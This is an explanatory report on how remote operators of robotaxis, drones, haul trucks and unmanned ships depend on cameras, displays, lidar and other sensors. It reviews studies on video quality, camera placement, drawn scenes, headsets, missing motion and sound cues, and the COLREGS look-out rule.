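# How remote operators of autonomous vehicles depend on sensors and interfaces

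## What remote operation is and what the operator relies on

In remote operation, a person away from a vehicle drives it, guides it or watches over it. Air forces have flown drones this way for decades, and mining companies run driverless haul trucks from distant control rooms. More recently, companies that run robotaxis (taxis with no driver on board) have employed people to help the cars remotely when the software meets something it cannot resolve. Companies call these people agents, specialists or tacticians; this report calls them all operators. An operator learns what is happening on the street through the vehicle's sensors, a data link and a screen, and can respond only with the commands that the interface offers.

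*Fleet response* (2024) explains how operators work at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. In one example, a car approaches roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern, and the software sends an operator a question about which lane they close. The operator sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D drawing of what the software has detected around the car, and can rewind the video to see how the scene came about. The software uses the operator's answer as one input alongside its own sensor data, and it controls the car throughout. According to Waymo, the software resolves the vast majority of such situations without help.

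### The loop from camera to command

Lu, Zhong and Shi's *Teleoperation Technologies for Enhancing Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* presents this exchange as a loop of six steps. Splitting the loop further, at each point where the information changes form, makes it easier to see where information gets lost.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Light, laser echoes, radar echoes | Camera images, measured distances |
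| Onboard processing | Images and distances | Labelled objects, predicted movements, a planned path, sometimes a question |
| Compression | Video and object data | A much smaller data stream |
| Network to the operator | The data stream | The same stream, later and at times with gaps |
| Display | The data stream | Video, a drawn scene, vehicle speed, messages |
| Human judgement | Whatever is on the screen | A decision |
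| Input device | A click, a drawn line or a turn of a wheel | A digital command |
| Network to the vehicle | The command | The same command, later |
| Vehicle response | The command and fresh sensor data | Movement, a stop or a refusal |

Information lost near the top of the table is also missing from every row below it. Lu and colleagues mention a leaf, mud or even a dragonfly on the camera. Neither more bandwidth nor a more careful operator can recover what these block from view.

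Onboard processing gives the operator two views of the street, a video and a 3D drawing. The video is fairly close to what the camera recorded, while the drawing shows only what the software detected and labelled. If the software misses a pedestrian, the operator can notice them only in the video.

The video is also too large to send uncompressed. One high-definition camera (1,920 by 1,080 pixels, 24 bits per pixel, 30 frames a second) produces about 1.5 gigabits of data every second, and a robotaxi has many cameras. Lu and colleagues say that sending high-resolution video requires 4 to 10 megabits a second or more, and they warn that a moving vehicle's cellular connection has trouble sustaining even that rate. To fit within that range, the encoder has to shrink one camera's stream by a factor of roughly 150 to 370, mostly by sending the changes between frames and dropping fine detail.

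Remote operation also involves a delay. In early 2026, seven companies answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey about their remote staff, and his office published the letters in one file that opens with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). Waymo reported in its letter a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for operators in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. These figures cover only transmission. The average time from request to advice, which includes the time a person needs to look and reply, is "a matter of seconds".

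Wolf and Diermeyer (2025), in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, asked nine experts to rate 57 items that an operator's screen might show, from engine speed to the weather. Five rated them for an operator who drives the vehicle remotely and four for one who only assists it. Camera video was the only item that all nine gave the top rating for the entire period from handover to handback. The panel was small, but the result fits the rest of the chain, in which operators work mainly by sight.

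The operator sends far less information to the vehicle than the vehicle sends to the operator. Lu and colleagues contrast low-level commands, such as turning 20 degrees to the right and speeding up by 10%, with high-level ones, where the operator picks from a menu or marks a new route and the vehicle works out the steering. The vehicle moves, the cameras record the result, and the loop starts again. An operator who steers remotely depends on every repetition of this loop, while one who only advises the vehicle may need it just once.

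### Who performs the driving task

Most of the industry takes its vocabulary from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard known as J3016 from the engineering standards body SAE International. The standard defines the "dynamic driving task" (DDT) as steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The DDT excludes choosing a destination or a departure time. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can carry out this whole task continuously.

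SAE defines remote driving as "real-time performance of part or all of the DDT and/or DDT fallback" by a remote driver. The DDT is the dynamic driving task, and fallback is the response when something fails or the vehicle leaves the conditions it was designed for. The remote driver brakes, steers and accelerates, and has the authority to overrule the automated driving system (ADS).

Remote assistance is the "event-driven provision, by a remotely located human, of information or advice" to a driverless vehicle so that it can continue its trip after meeting a situation that the automated driving system (ADS) cannot manage. The ADS performs the entire driving task, even while the person is helping.

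SAE's magazine, *Autonomous Vehicle Engineering* (2021), uses a passing manoeuvre to illustrate the difference between remote driving and remote assistance. A driverless vehicle that cannot get by signals the operations centre. In remote driving, the operator then drives the vehicle past using a joystick with a wireless link to the steering and brakes, whereas in remote assistance the operator sends instructions and the ADS does the driving.

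In SAE's own example of remote assistance, a vehicle stops for an object in its lane that seems too large to drive over. An operator looks through the vehicle's cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. Companies stress that the ADS checks all advice. Interiano writes that Aurora's trucks act on a suggestion "only if and when" they can do so safely, and Waymo points to a car that held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. That check works well for the cyclist, whom the car's sensors had picked up, but it can do much less for the bag. There the vehicle stopped because its software had misjudged the object, so the advice is useful only if the software defers to the operator on that point. If the operator is wrong and the bag has something in it, the onboard check is much less likely to catch the mistake.

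The 2023 edition of the British Standards Institution's *Connected and automated mobility. Vocabulary*, which the institution withdrew in March 2025, defines remote monitoring as "continual oversight of vehicle operation from beyond line-of-sight". A person may watch one vehicle or several while the ADS drives. SAE does not define the term. It uses "monitor" as a general word for sensing and processing by people or machines, and "supervise" only for a driver using partial automation.

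The boundary with remote driving is somewhat blurred, because BSI also counts watching the road "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention" as remote driving. By that definition, a person who monitors one vehicle, ready to press a stop button, is driving it even if they never press the button.

Companies combine these forms in different ways. Waymo's operators wait for requests and do not monitor any particular car. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, wrote to Markey that its staff monitor the fleet and give guidance on request. Tesla wrote in its letter that operators may drive a stuck car slowly as a last resort. SAE avoids the word "teleoperation" because some writers use it to mean remote driving and others, including Lu and colleagues, use it for all three forms.

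### Operating conditions and the minimal risk condition

Nearly every ADS works only within limits that its developer sets in advance. SAE calls these limits the operational design domain, and they may concern place, weather, time of day, speed or type of road. In one of SAE's examples, a vehicle drives only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. In another, a truck carries parts by day along one fixed route from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away.

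The SAE level of automation largely determines how much depends on the operator when something goes wrong. At Level 3 the ADS drives, but a person, who may be in a remote centre, has to be ready to take over when the system issues an alert, and missing that alert removes a layer of safety. At Level 4 the ADS must be able to handle the failure alone by bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, so a slow operator should in principle only cause delay.

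SAE describes the minimal risk condition as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. In the fullest version, the vehicle switches on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and calls for help, but the definition also covers a vehicle that halts in its lane. BSI gives the example of a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser distance sensor), which might do best to stop on the spot. "Minimal" therefore means the least risk available to that vehicle at that moment, and on a busy road that risk may still be high.

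Much of the demand for operators comes from the need to get stopped vehicles moving again. AVSC (2023), an industry safety consortium, uses the word "trigger" for conditions that exceed what the ADS can handle and that may lead the vehicle to request assistance. Lu and colleagues calculate that even a car able to handle 99% of situations would be stuck for 8 minutes of a 12-hour day (1% of 12 hours is closer to 7 minutes). The triggers change as the software improves. Motional, a robotaxi company, told Markey in a letter that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. If other companies have had the same experience, a growing share of the questions operators get are odd rather than easy.

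### Supervisory control and present use

The idea behind remote assistance is older than the robotaxi. In 1967 William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described what they called supervisory control. They were studying the remote control of mechanical arms, with space work in mind. A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to reach the Moon and return, so an operator who moves an arm directly over such a link has to make a small movement, stop, and wait to see the result. Ferrell and Sheridan proposed putting a computer at the far end. The person sets a goal, the computer carries it out using its own sensors, and the person watches and sets a new goal when necessary. Sheridan spent much of his later career extending the idea to aircraft, power plants and other automated systems.

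A generation later, Fong and Thorpe (2001) still held in *Vehicle Teleoperation Interfaces* that remotely operated vehicles would always need humans to be involved, and concluded that the interface had to be as capable as possible.

Robotaxis are now the most visible use of remote operation. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and more than 400,000 rides a week as of February 2026, with about 70 operators on duty worldwide at any time. Aurora supports its driverless trucks from Coppell, Texas, and from Pittsburgh. Away from public roads, military crews fly drones over satellite links, and Rio Tinto's staff in Perth oversee haul trucks at iron-ore mines about 1,500 kilometres away. In Norway, people on shore monitor the electric container ship *Yara Birkeland*. Senator Markey's office found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their road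 vehicles need help.

### Situation awareness

An operator can have a clear picture on the screen and still not understand what is happening on the street. The usual account of that understanding comes from Mica Endsley, an American engineer who studies how people work with complex systems. Her 1995 theory divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is in a scene, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next.

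Suppose a robotaxi has stopped behind a delivery van that blocks half of a narrow street. At the first level, the operator notices the van, its blinking hazard lights, its open rear doors and a pair of shoes visible beneath one of them. At the second level, the operator infers from these details that somebody is unloading the van, so it is not queueing and will not move for a while. At the third level, the operator predicts that in the next few seconds the person behind the door will probably step back with a parcel into the gap that the robotaxi would use.

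The higher levels depend on the first. If compression has blurred the shoes into the road surface, the operator sees an unattended van with a free gap beside it, and can make a dangerous suggestion even if their reasoning is sound. Nothing on the screen would reveal the mistake, because the place where the shoes should be looks like ordinary road.

Timing makes this harder, because an operator who answers requests joins only after the car has stopped and sent a question, and has to reconstruct what came before. A driver in the car would have watched the courier climb out and walk round to the back. Waymo's rewind function can show some of this, provided the operator takes the time to use it and the cameras were pointing the right way.

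## What cameras and screens show, and what they leave out

Whether a courier's shoes show up on the operator's screen depends first on how many pixels they cover in the camera's image. A camera has a fixed number of pixels, spread across the angle of the street that its lens takes in (the field of view). An image 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view has 32 pixels per degree. A courier 0.5 m wide, standing 50 m away, spans about 0.57 degrees, or about 18 pixels. With a 120-degree lens, each degree gets 16 pixels, so the courier spans about 9, and a shoe 10 cm wide shrinks from almost 4 pixels to about 2.

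These figures assume that the lens spreads pixels evenly across the view. An ordinary lens that keeps straight lines straight stretches the edges of a wide picture, which leaves fewer pixels for the middle. In a 120-degree view, a person straight ahead gets only 5 or 6 pixels.

Someone with normal eyesight can make out details about a sixtieth of a degree across, hence the usual figure of 60 pixels per degree. At that density the person at 50 m would be 34 pixels wide. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2024), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, measured the limit and found it higher for most patterns. It was 94 pixels per degree for black and white and 89 for red and green, but 53 for yellow and violet. So even the 60-degree camera gives an operator only a third to a half of the detail that a bystander at the kerb could see. The bystander can also turn the sharpest part of their vision to anything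 that catches their attention.

Cameras on research vehicles often provide far fewer than 32 pixels per degree. In *Revisiting Direct Control*, Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki (2026) tested remote driving with a car-sized vehicle whose three cameras each had 960 pixels across an 84-degree field of view. That is about 11 pixels per degree, so a person 50 m away would appear only 6 to 7 pixels wide.

The screen also makes objects look smaller. A 24-inch monitor fills about 48 degrees of the operator's view from 60 cm away. If it shows a 120-degree image, everything appears at about 40% of its natural size, so a person 50 m away looks as small as someone 125 m away. Showing several camera views side by side on one monitor shrinks objects further.

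### Frame rate, compression and contrast

Video is a series of still images, and the vehicle keeps moving between them. At 50 km/h it travels 93 cm between frames at 15 frames a second, the rate in Kuczma and colleagues' vehicle, and 46 cm at 30. Georg (2024), in *Konzeption und Langzeittest der Mensch-Maschine-Schnittstelle für die Teleoperation von automatisierten Fahrzeugen*, explains that automated vehicles process camera images fewer than 20 times a second because of the computing power required. This is one of several ways in which a camera system that suits the software is a poor fit for a remote driver, who would benefit from a higher frame rate and the shorter delay it brings.

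Compression also slows the operator's reactions. Hoffmann, Willert and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the Influence of Image Quality on Operator Reaction Times*, filmed 20 street scenes in which a ball rolls onto the road from a hidden spot, and encoded each scene at five quality settings. Thirty-four people then watched the videos with a foot on the brake pedal. They braked 578 milliseconds after the whole ball had come into view at the best setting, 729 milliseconds at the second worst, and 939 at the worst. A car at 50 km/h travels 5 m in the 361 milliseconds between the best and worst results. One participant, watching at the worst setting, never reacted to the ball.

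The participants were not driving, so the absolute times do not apply on the road. They remarked that the ball was easy to spot even in poor video because it moved, and that a stationary object might be harder. This matters for remote assistance, where the question is often about a stationary object, such as SAE's empty bag.

The evidence is mixed on whether operators can tell when their video has become too poor. Participants in Hoffmann and colleagues' study rated the picture lower one quality setting before their reactions slowed. In *Longtime Effects of Videoquality, Videocanvases and Displays on Situation Awareness during Teleoperation*, a five-week study with recorded drives, Georg, Putz and Diermeyer (2020) compared video at 15 and 5 megabits a second, shared between six cameras in each case. Video quality affected several measures of situation awareness, including how well people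 judged their position in the lane, but over all scenes it made no significant difference to their satisfaction.

Hoffmann and colleagues had people rate the picture after every clip, while Georg and colleagues asked about topics such as workload and usability. People can probably see that a picture is bad when they concentrate on it, but they may not notice when they are busy with the job, so a company should not wait for its operators to complain.

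Contrast is a separate problem that more bandwidth does not solve. Ordinary video uses 24 bits per pixel, which allows 256 brightness levels each for red, green and blue. On a street with low sun and deep shade, the camera must fit a much larger range of brightness into those levels, and parts of the image come out plain white or plain black. If the courier is standing in the van's shadow, they may be in a black part. Automated vehicles usually carry several cameras with different exposure settings, as Georg notes, but an operator watching a single feed sees only that camera's exposure.

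### Where the cameras sit

Kuczma and colleagues mounted their cameras 0.6 m above the ground, about the height of a car's headlights, because they had placed them mainly for the vehicle's software. From that height, the road looks almost edge-on. Two points on the road 20 m and 25 m ahead are only about 4 pixels apart in the image, so they are hard to tell apart. The same camera at 3.2 m would show them about 20 pixels apart. *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance, situation awareness* (Schrank, Kaas and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that used this height for the driver's-eye view in a simulated shuttle bus. A higher camera does not always help, though. Schrank and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bernhard and Hecht in which people misjudged distances with rear-view cameras in both high and low positions.

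Engineers join images from several cameras into one to show more of the street. Because the cameras are in different places, a near object appears against a different part of the background in each image, and software can align the images for only one distance at a time. Suppose two cameras are 50 cm apart and the software aligns their images for objects 20 m away. The position of a pedestrian 2 m from the vehicle will then differ between the images by about 13 degrees, which is nearly the pedestrian's full width. Where the images join, the pedestrian may appear twice or largely disappear.

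### The keyhole problem

A driver who notices movement at the edge of their vision turns to look, and keeps a sense of how what they see relates to the rest of the scene. A remote operator loses this ability at the edge of the camera picture. They see part of the scene in detail, but nothing on the screen draws their attention to what lies outside it. Researchers call this the keyhole problem, a name that goes back to *Envisioning human-robot coordination in future operations* (Woods, Tittle and colleagues, 2004).

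Drone crews compare the camera's narrow view to looking through a soda straw. From 3,000 m up, a camera with a 2-degree field of view covers a patch of ground about 105 m across. To search an area of 5 km by 5 km, a crew has to look at nearly 2,300 such patches. At five seconds each, this takes more than three hours, during which people on the ground can walk from an unsearched patch into one the crew has already searched.

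The effect of the camera view depends on the task. In the research that Schrank and colleagues review, people found objects faster and navigated better with a first-person view, which shows the scene as a driver would see it. They did better with a view from behind and above the vehicle when they had to understand the whole area. A keyhole view may therefore be good enough for telling whether the object ahead is a bag, but much less so for judging whether it is safe to reverse away from it.

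Adding cameras to fill gaps in the view also gives the operator more places to look. In a doctoral thesis on remote operators, Mutzenich (2022) found that people had worse situation awareness when they also had a rear-view feed. In *Far Out*, Graf (2024) tried to make switching between cameras easier with software that used the operator's head position and gaze to predict which camera they needed. This saves some effort, but the operator still needs a reason to look in the right direction.

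### Judging distance and speed

A flat picture preserves many of the cues people use to judge distance. Near things still cover far things, kerbs converge towards the horizon, and a car looks smaller when it is further away. The picture loses the cues that depend on having two eyes and a movable head at the scene. Each eye gets a slightly different view of a near object, and a driver who is unsure about a gap can lean to one side to see how it changes.

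A single camera image offers neither of these. According to Georg, the loss is worst close to the vehicle, where another car may fill the whole picture and its size no longer helps much in judging its distance. These short distances also matter most for avoiding a collision.

When the vehicle is moving, the operator regains some sense of depth, because near objects shift across the picture faster than far ones. But a robotaxi has usually stopped by the time it sends a request for help, so the operator has to judge the gap beside the delivery van from a stationary camera. The rewind function may be more useful here than the live picture, since it shows the street as the car approached.

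People judge speed largely by how fast the scene streams past, and it streams fastest at the sides. At 50 km/h, a post 3 m to the side of the car's path crosses the view at about 66 degrees a second when it is 30 degrees off centre, and at about 200 when it is 60 degrees off centre. A camera with a 60-degree field of view shows nothing beyond 30 degrees off centre, so the drive looks slower than it is. A wider lens captures the faster motion at the sides, but a monitor that shows the image at 40% of its natural size reduces the 200 degrees a second to about 80.

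*Human Performance Issues and User Interface Design for Teleoperated Robots* (Chen, Haas and Barnes, 2007) reviews more than 150 papers and lists low frame rates, limited bandwidth and two-dimensional views among the causes of poor performance. Mutzenich adds that remote drivers cannot feel the push of the seat or the tyres on the road, which makes the vehicle's speed harder to judge.

### What other sensors add

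Lidar fills part of this gap. It sends out laser pulses and times the echoes, day and night, and software can draw the points as a 3D scene that the operator can view from any angle. The distances are accurate, but the points can be sparse. The lidar on Kuczma and colleagues' vehicle had 512 beams to a full turn. At 50 m, neighbouring beams are 61 cm apart, so either one column of points or none lands on a person 0.5 m wide. To avoid overloading the operator, the researchers also filtered out the ground, using a height threshold of 20 cm. This makes cars and walls stand out, but it may remove a kerb or a toy along with the road.

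Thermal cameras record heat, so a pedestrian or a deer stands out against cold asphalt at night. This makes the cameras popular on drones. Contrast is lower on a hot day, and window glass blocks the heat of anyone behind it. The images also lack colour and most lettering. The operator can often tell that somebody is there but not what they are holding, and drone crews have misread such images with fatal results.

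Software can also draw boxes around the objects it has detected. Schrank and colleagues tested this with 37 people acting as remote assistants for a shuttle bus. The bus had stopped at a junction where the traffic light had failed, and participants had to press a button when there was a safe gap for it to turn left. In half of the trials, fog cut visibility to 25 m, which oncoming cars covered in just over two seconds. Fog led to more collisions and tighter gaps when there were no boxes, but people who had them did about as well in fog as in clear weather, though they took longer to decide. They may have been more careful, or the boxes may have given them more to look at.

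The experiment did not include missing or incorrect boxes. On a real street, fog that hides a cyclist from the camera can also hide them from the detection software, so the box may be missing when the operator needs it most.

A box also does not show why an object matters. In *Evaluation of Different HMIs to Improve Operator Hazard Perception and User Experience*, Srinivasan, Tribulowski and Lindner (2024) showed 37 people real street videos with and without boxes. With boxes, people found the task easier (2.2 versus 2.7 on a seven-point difficulty scale) and identified the hazard more often. The improvement came mainly from scenes with an indirect warning sign, such as a child's scooter between parked cars. But six people found the boxes on such objects misleading, and seven did not consider an empty pram or stationary bikes a hazard, although a child might have run out from behind them.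 In terms of Endsley's levels, the box helped people perceive the object, but they still had to work out what it meant. The researchers had also chosen to mark these objects as possible hazards, which a vehicle's software might not do.

### What a drawn scene hides

According to Wolf and Diermeyer, the displays that Cruise, Motional and Zoox have made public all show a drawn scene beside the camera feeds. This makes sense because object data needs far less bandwidth than video, and a simplified picture can be easier to read. *How different levels of semantic segmentation affect human perception of driving scenes* reports two user studies of scenes in which only certain types of object were coloured in. These scenes were commonly as good as realistic video, and sometimes better, for noticing hazards and understanding the situation.

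A pedestrian the software fails to detect doesn't appear in the drawing, and nothing warns the operator. An operator who sees fog or blocky shadows on video knows to be careful, but a drawing stays crisp however bad the data behind it is. Classification mistakes are just as hard to see, because a pile of rubbish that the software misclassifies as a parked car appears as a neat parked car. Even a correct drawing of a pedestrian usually doesn't show that they are looking at their phone.

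An interface could mark the areas that no sensor has covered, or show how certain the software is about each object. In Wolf and Diermeyer's study, experts rated possible displays for remote assistance on a scale where 1 meant "nice to have" and 2 meant "necessary". Showing the software's confidence got less than 1 on average, so the researchers left it out of their design. Highlighting obstacles got 1.5. Only four people gave ratings, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that designers could easily end up with an interface that shows what the software has found without showing how sure it is. For now, the best protection against a missed object is probably to keep the video next to the drawing and train operators to compare them.

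### Views from above

A bird's-eye view shows the vehicle and its surroundings from overhead, as a drawing or as an image that software assembles from several cameras. It makes clearances easy to judge but shows objects from an unfamiliar angle. Boker and Lanir (2023), in *Bird's Eye View Effect on Situational Awareness in Remote Driving*, compared a normal front view with two layouts that added a bird's-eye view. The addition did not improve situation awareness, and in some cases it made important features harder to notice.

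Kuczma and colleagues set out to challenge this result by having people actually drive. Eighteen participants, mostly students, steered the vehicle by remote control around a course of cones in a car park, once with each of three displays.

| Display | Usability (out of 100, higher is better) | Workload (out of 100, lower is better) | Time | Collisions | Distance from stop line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
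| Three cameras | 64.7 | 42.7 | 149 s | 1.5 | 45 cm |
| Lidar only, seen from above and behind | 51.1 | 48.0 | 168 s | 1.9 | 28 cm |
| Front camera plus lidar seen from above | 77.9 | 34.6 | 144 s | 1.6 | 27 cm |

The participants clearly liked the combined display best, but the results do not support the researchers' conclusion that it "maximizes safety margins". Collisions did not differ significantly between the displays, and the cameras alone had the fewest. The combined display was significantly faster and produced a significantly lower workload only when compared with lidar alone. The distances from the stop line are consistent with the idea that lidar helps people judge where the front of the vehicle is, but the researchers do not report a significant difference in those distances.

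The choice of view made little difference overall in Schrank and colleagues' junction experiment, which compared a driver's-eye view, a view from behind and above, and a view straight down. People decided slightly faster with the view straight down than with the view from behind, but their decisions were not clearly safer. The view from behind did worse in fog, but the boxes made up for that.

The different tasks may help explain why these results differ. Boker and Lanir tested what people noticed, and a view from above makes things harder to recognise. Kuczma and colleagues had people squeeze past cones at low speed, where it helps to see the distances. A bird's-eye view would probably help an operator manoeuvre a stuck vehicle out of a tight spot, but not work out what a police officer is signalling.

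### Headsets and monitors

A headset lets the operator look around by turning their head, which ought to help with the keyhole problem. Mutzenich found that people watching 360-degree video reacted faster and more accurately with a headset than with a screen. But in Georg and colleagues' five-week study, the display made no significant difference to quality. Participants preferred the headset, even though it was the display most sensitive to poor video.

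*Remote Monitoring and Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) compares a headset with a workstation that a company already uses. In the first of its three experiments, with 16 people, a virtual copy of the workstation did no better than the real one. In the second, with 24, the headset helped people concentrate by shutting out the room, but problems with vision and comfort outweighed this benefit. The third, also with 24, used newer headsets, and participants' comments suggested that these might eventually match monitors.

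Headset resolution is part of the problem. A headset spreads its pixels across a wide view, and according to UploadVR's *Cambridge Meta researchers prove retinal resolution far higher than 60 PPD*, affordable models now reach 25 pixels per degree and more expensive ones, such as the Apple Vision Pro, about 35. The Varjo XR-4 reaches 51 in the centre. At 25 pixels per degree and natural size, the person at 50 m is 14 pixels wide, so an affordable headset loses some of the detail that even the 60-degree camera recorded. With better headsets, the camera and the compression limit the detail instead, and a sharp, enlarged picture makes their faults easier to see.

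The case for headsets is therefore strongest where operators need to look around a lot and have a good connection to the vehicle. A monitor is probably the better choice for operators who answer short questions all day, especially as headsets can also cause motion sickness.

### How much to show

Experts ask for a lot of information. Graf's research on what operators need began with two studies of automotive professionals, the first with 18 participants and the second with 10. The studies produced 80 statements about what an interface should provide, in 12 groups, and the researchers picked out 20 statements as essential for safe operation. Wolf and Diermeyer drew their 57 possible display items from a survey of more than 60 existing interfaces. Their experts gave 35 of the 57 an average rating of at least "nice to have" for when an operator is assisting a vehicle.

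The information an operator needs also depends on the kind of remote operation. The experts in Wolf and Diermeyer's study rated the map and the route as more important for remote assistance, and the highlighting of traffic signs, lights and road users as more important for remote driving. The difference was largest at the handover, when highlighted obstacles scored 1.8 for remote driving and 0.75 for remote assistance.

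The argument against showing operators everything is that they have to divide their visual attention. Kuczma and colleagues cite early experiments by Keskinpala and Adams in which people worked harder and performed worse when a small handheld screen combined video with distance data. Kuczma and colleagues' own combined display did not have these effects, perhaps because it used a full-sized monitor and showed distances that the drivers wanted to know.

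Wolf and Diermeyer tested a display that showed less information while a car was driving itself and added the rest when the car asked for help. In their online experiment, 36 people watched a car drive itself and then guided it along a street by clicking on photographs. With this display, people finished in 65 seconds on average, compared with 77 seconds with a display that showed all the information throughout. They also rated its usability higher, at 77 out of 100 compared with 69.

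This is weaker evidence against clutter than it seems, because all the participants used the full version first and had already practised the scene when they repeated it with the leaner one. A third of them also said they noticed no difference between the two. The rear-view result in Mutzenich's thesis is better evidence that extra information can do harm.

Deciding what to remove is also harder than it looks, because people do not miss information until they need it. Participants in the online experiment rated the displays of latency and network quality about 1 out of 2, while the experts rated both 1.5. The participants clicked through still photographs, so they had no live link that could slow down or fail.

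## Missing sound, motion and touch

People on board a vehicle learn a lot about it without looking. They feel it brake, hear the engine labour and notice when the steering goes light. Many remote stations pass on little of this, so the operator must get the information from a dial or the video, or do without it.

| Cue on board | What it tells a person | Work that suffers without it |
|---|---|---|
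| Acceleration | The vehicle is braking, turning, sliding or heaving | Smooth braking, choosing a speed for a bend, catching a skid, handling a ship in waves |
| Vibration | The road is rough, a tyre is flat, the water is shallow | Matching speed to the surface, avoiding grounding |
| Steering resistance | How well the front tyres grip | Small corrections in the lane, noticing ice |
| Engine note | Speed, load, a developing fault | Holding a speed without watching the dial, early repairs |
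| Sirens, horns, voices | Somebody out of view is coming or needs attention | Making way for an ambulance, answering another ship |
| Wind | Strength and direction of gusts | Keeping a tall truck in its lane, berthing a ship |

The balance organs of the inner ear respond to acceleration and tilt, not speed. A passenger with closed eyes on a smooth motorway cannot tell 60 km/h from 100 by balance alone, but feels a skid at once. Losing this sense hampers remote operators most during braking, cornering and rough water, and very little during steady cruising.

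Video can be a poor replacement for feeling a ship move. If a ship rises and falls by 1 m either side of its average height every 8 seconds, its acceleration peaks at about 0.6 m/s², several times what most people need to notice movement. Seen from a bridge 30 m above the water, the same movement shifts the horizon by about 0.006 degrees, or a fifth of a pixel for a camera with 32 pixels per degree. An operator ashore may see the bow pitch and the spray fly, but will hardly see the ship's rise and fall.

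### Ship sense

Ship sense is the craft of handling a ship by feel as well as by instruments. In heavy weather, an officer feels how hard the bow slams and how the hull rolls, and slows down or turns to meet the waves at a better angle. In *Ship sense*, Prison surveyed working mariners about this skill. The mariners attributed it largely to experience and training, and considered the sense of acceleration and balance almost as important as vision. In a later study with the same main title, Prison, Dahlman and Lundh interviewed eight master mariners and described good ship handling as a search for harmony between the ship and its surroundings.

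A shore control centre takes the officer out of those surroundings. In *Situation awareness in remote control centres for unmanned ships*, Porathe and Prison describe the plan of MUNIN, a European research project on unmanned cargo ships. A crew would take the ship in and out of port, and software would sail it across the ocean while people ashore watched and took control if the software faltered. Porathe and Prison expected the people ashore to have particular trouble maintaining situation awareness through sensors alone.

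In *From desk to field*, Man, Lundh and colleagues (2015) had four master mariners and a ship's engineer try out a prototype of the centre for two days. Each operator watched six simulated ships on dashboards with green, yellow and red flags. The scenarios included engine faults, heavy weather and another ship that broke the collision rules. "Here we don't feel the wave, the sound of the engines," said one participant, who asked for onboard cameras with sound to check what was going on. Another comment was "I didn't have the sense of the urgency".

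It is hard to say how much of this came from not feeling the waves. The participants had about two hours to get used to the centre, and some alarms came late because the researchers had set the thresholds badly, which would also have weakened the sense of urgency. The trial identified what mariners miss, but it had no comparison with a real bridge, so it couldn't measure how much worse they handle a ship without it.

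Engineers also lose sensory cues when they work remotely. For *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries*, Man and Persson (2026) visited ferries and control centres in the Nordic countries and gathered the views of 44 maritime professionals, 17 of them engineers or technical experts. Engineers said they often relied on odd sounds and smells, such as burning insulation, to find a fault before an alarm sounded. Ashore they would have to wait for the alarm, and engineers on one hybrid ferry estimated that nearly half of its alarms were false. A company can install vibration sensors and smoke detectors, but these only detect faults that someone anticipated.

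On inland ships, an echo sounder can make up for the missing vibration in shallow water. When a ship enters shallow water, the flow under the hull speeds up, the ship sinks lower and the rudder may respond poorly. A person in the wheelhouse may feel this as vibration, according to *Exploration of safety risks in remote controlled sailing*, a study for the Dutch waterways authority (Schipper and Hijdra, 2025). By day, a remote operator can see other signs on camera, such as a higher stern wave or water dropping at the banks. These signs aren't visible at night, so Schipper and Hijdra want every control centre to have an echo sounder reading, and remote operation to stop if the reading fails in the dark.

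The echo sounder measures depth more precisely than a person can judge it from a shaking floor, but only beneath the sensor. The operator also has to look at it, whereas a person can feel vibration while busy with something else. Few ships are operated remotely yet, so the recommendation is based on task analysis, observation and expert judgement rather than accident figures.

### Sight and hearing under Rule 5

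A ship with nobody on the bridge to see or hear also raises a legal problem. Rule 5 of the international collision regulations, as reproduced in Nautical Know How's *Rule 5*, requires a "proper look-out by sight and hearing", and by any other means that suit the conditions, to allow a full appraisal of the situation and the risk of collision. The rule does not specify whether the person keeping the look-out must be on board.

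MySailing's *COLREGS* argues for a broad reading, in which "seeing" and "hearing" include cameras and microphones. A ship with an empty bridge could then comply if it had the right equipment. Marine Link, however, cites American courts, which have held that another vessel is "in sight" only when a person sees it with their own eyes, and that radar detection does not count.

Much depends on those two words, because the usual rules about which ship gives way apply only between vessels in sight of one another. If camera images do not count, it is unclear which rules a remotely operated ship should follow on a clear day. But radar is a weak comparison for live video. Watching video is close to looking through binoculars, while software that marks a dot as "vessel" is closer to radar, so courts could reasonably accept live video as sight but not the software's labels.

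Ships offer a precedent for relaying sound to operators who can't hear it directly. *Adoption of New and Amended Performance Standards for Navigational Equipment* (1998), from the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency, sets out how microphones may bring outside sound signals onto a closed bridge. The equipment must pick up sound from all directions between 70 and 820 hertz, play it through a loudspeaker and show its approximate direction for at least 3 seconds. The display must at least distinguish ahead from behind and left from right. Direction matters in fog because a ship has to slow down when its crew hears a fog signal that seems to come from ahead.

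ABB, an engineering company that sells ship automation, builds on this precedent. It argues that regulators have already accepted electronic hearing, so only eyesight remains to be replaced. But IMO wrote the standard for an officer who is on the ship and can step outside. The standard's frequency range suits ships' whistles, but much of what makes speech intelligible lies above it, so equipment that only meets the minimum could make a shout from a small boat hard to understand. IMO also tells installers to keep the microphones away from the ship's own noise, which makes sense for a lookout but removes the sounds an engineer would want.

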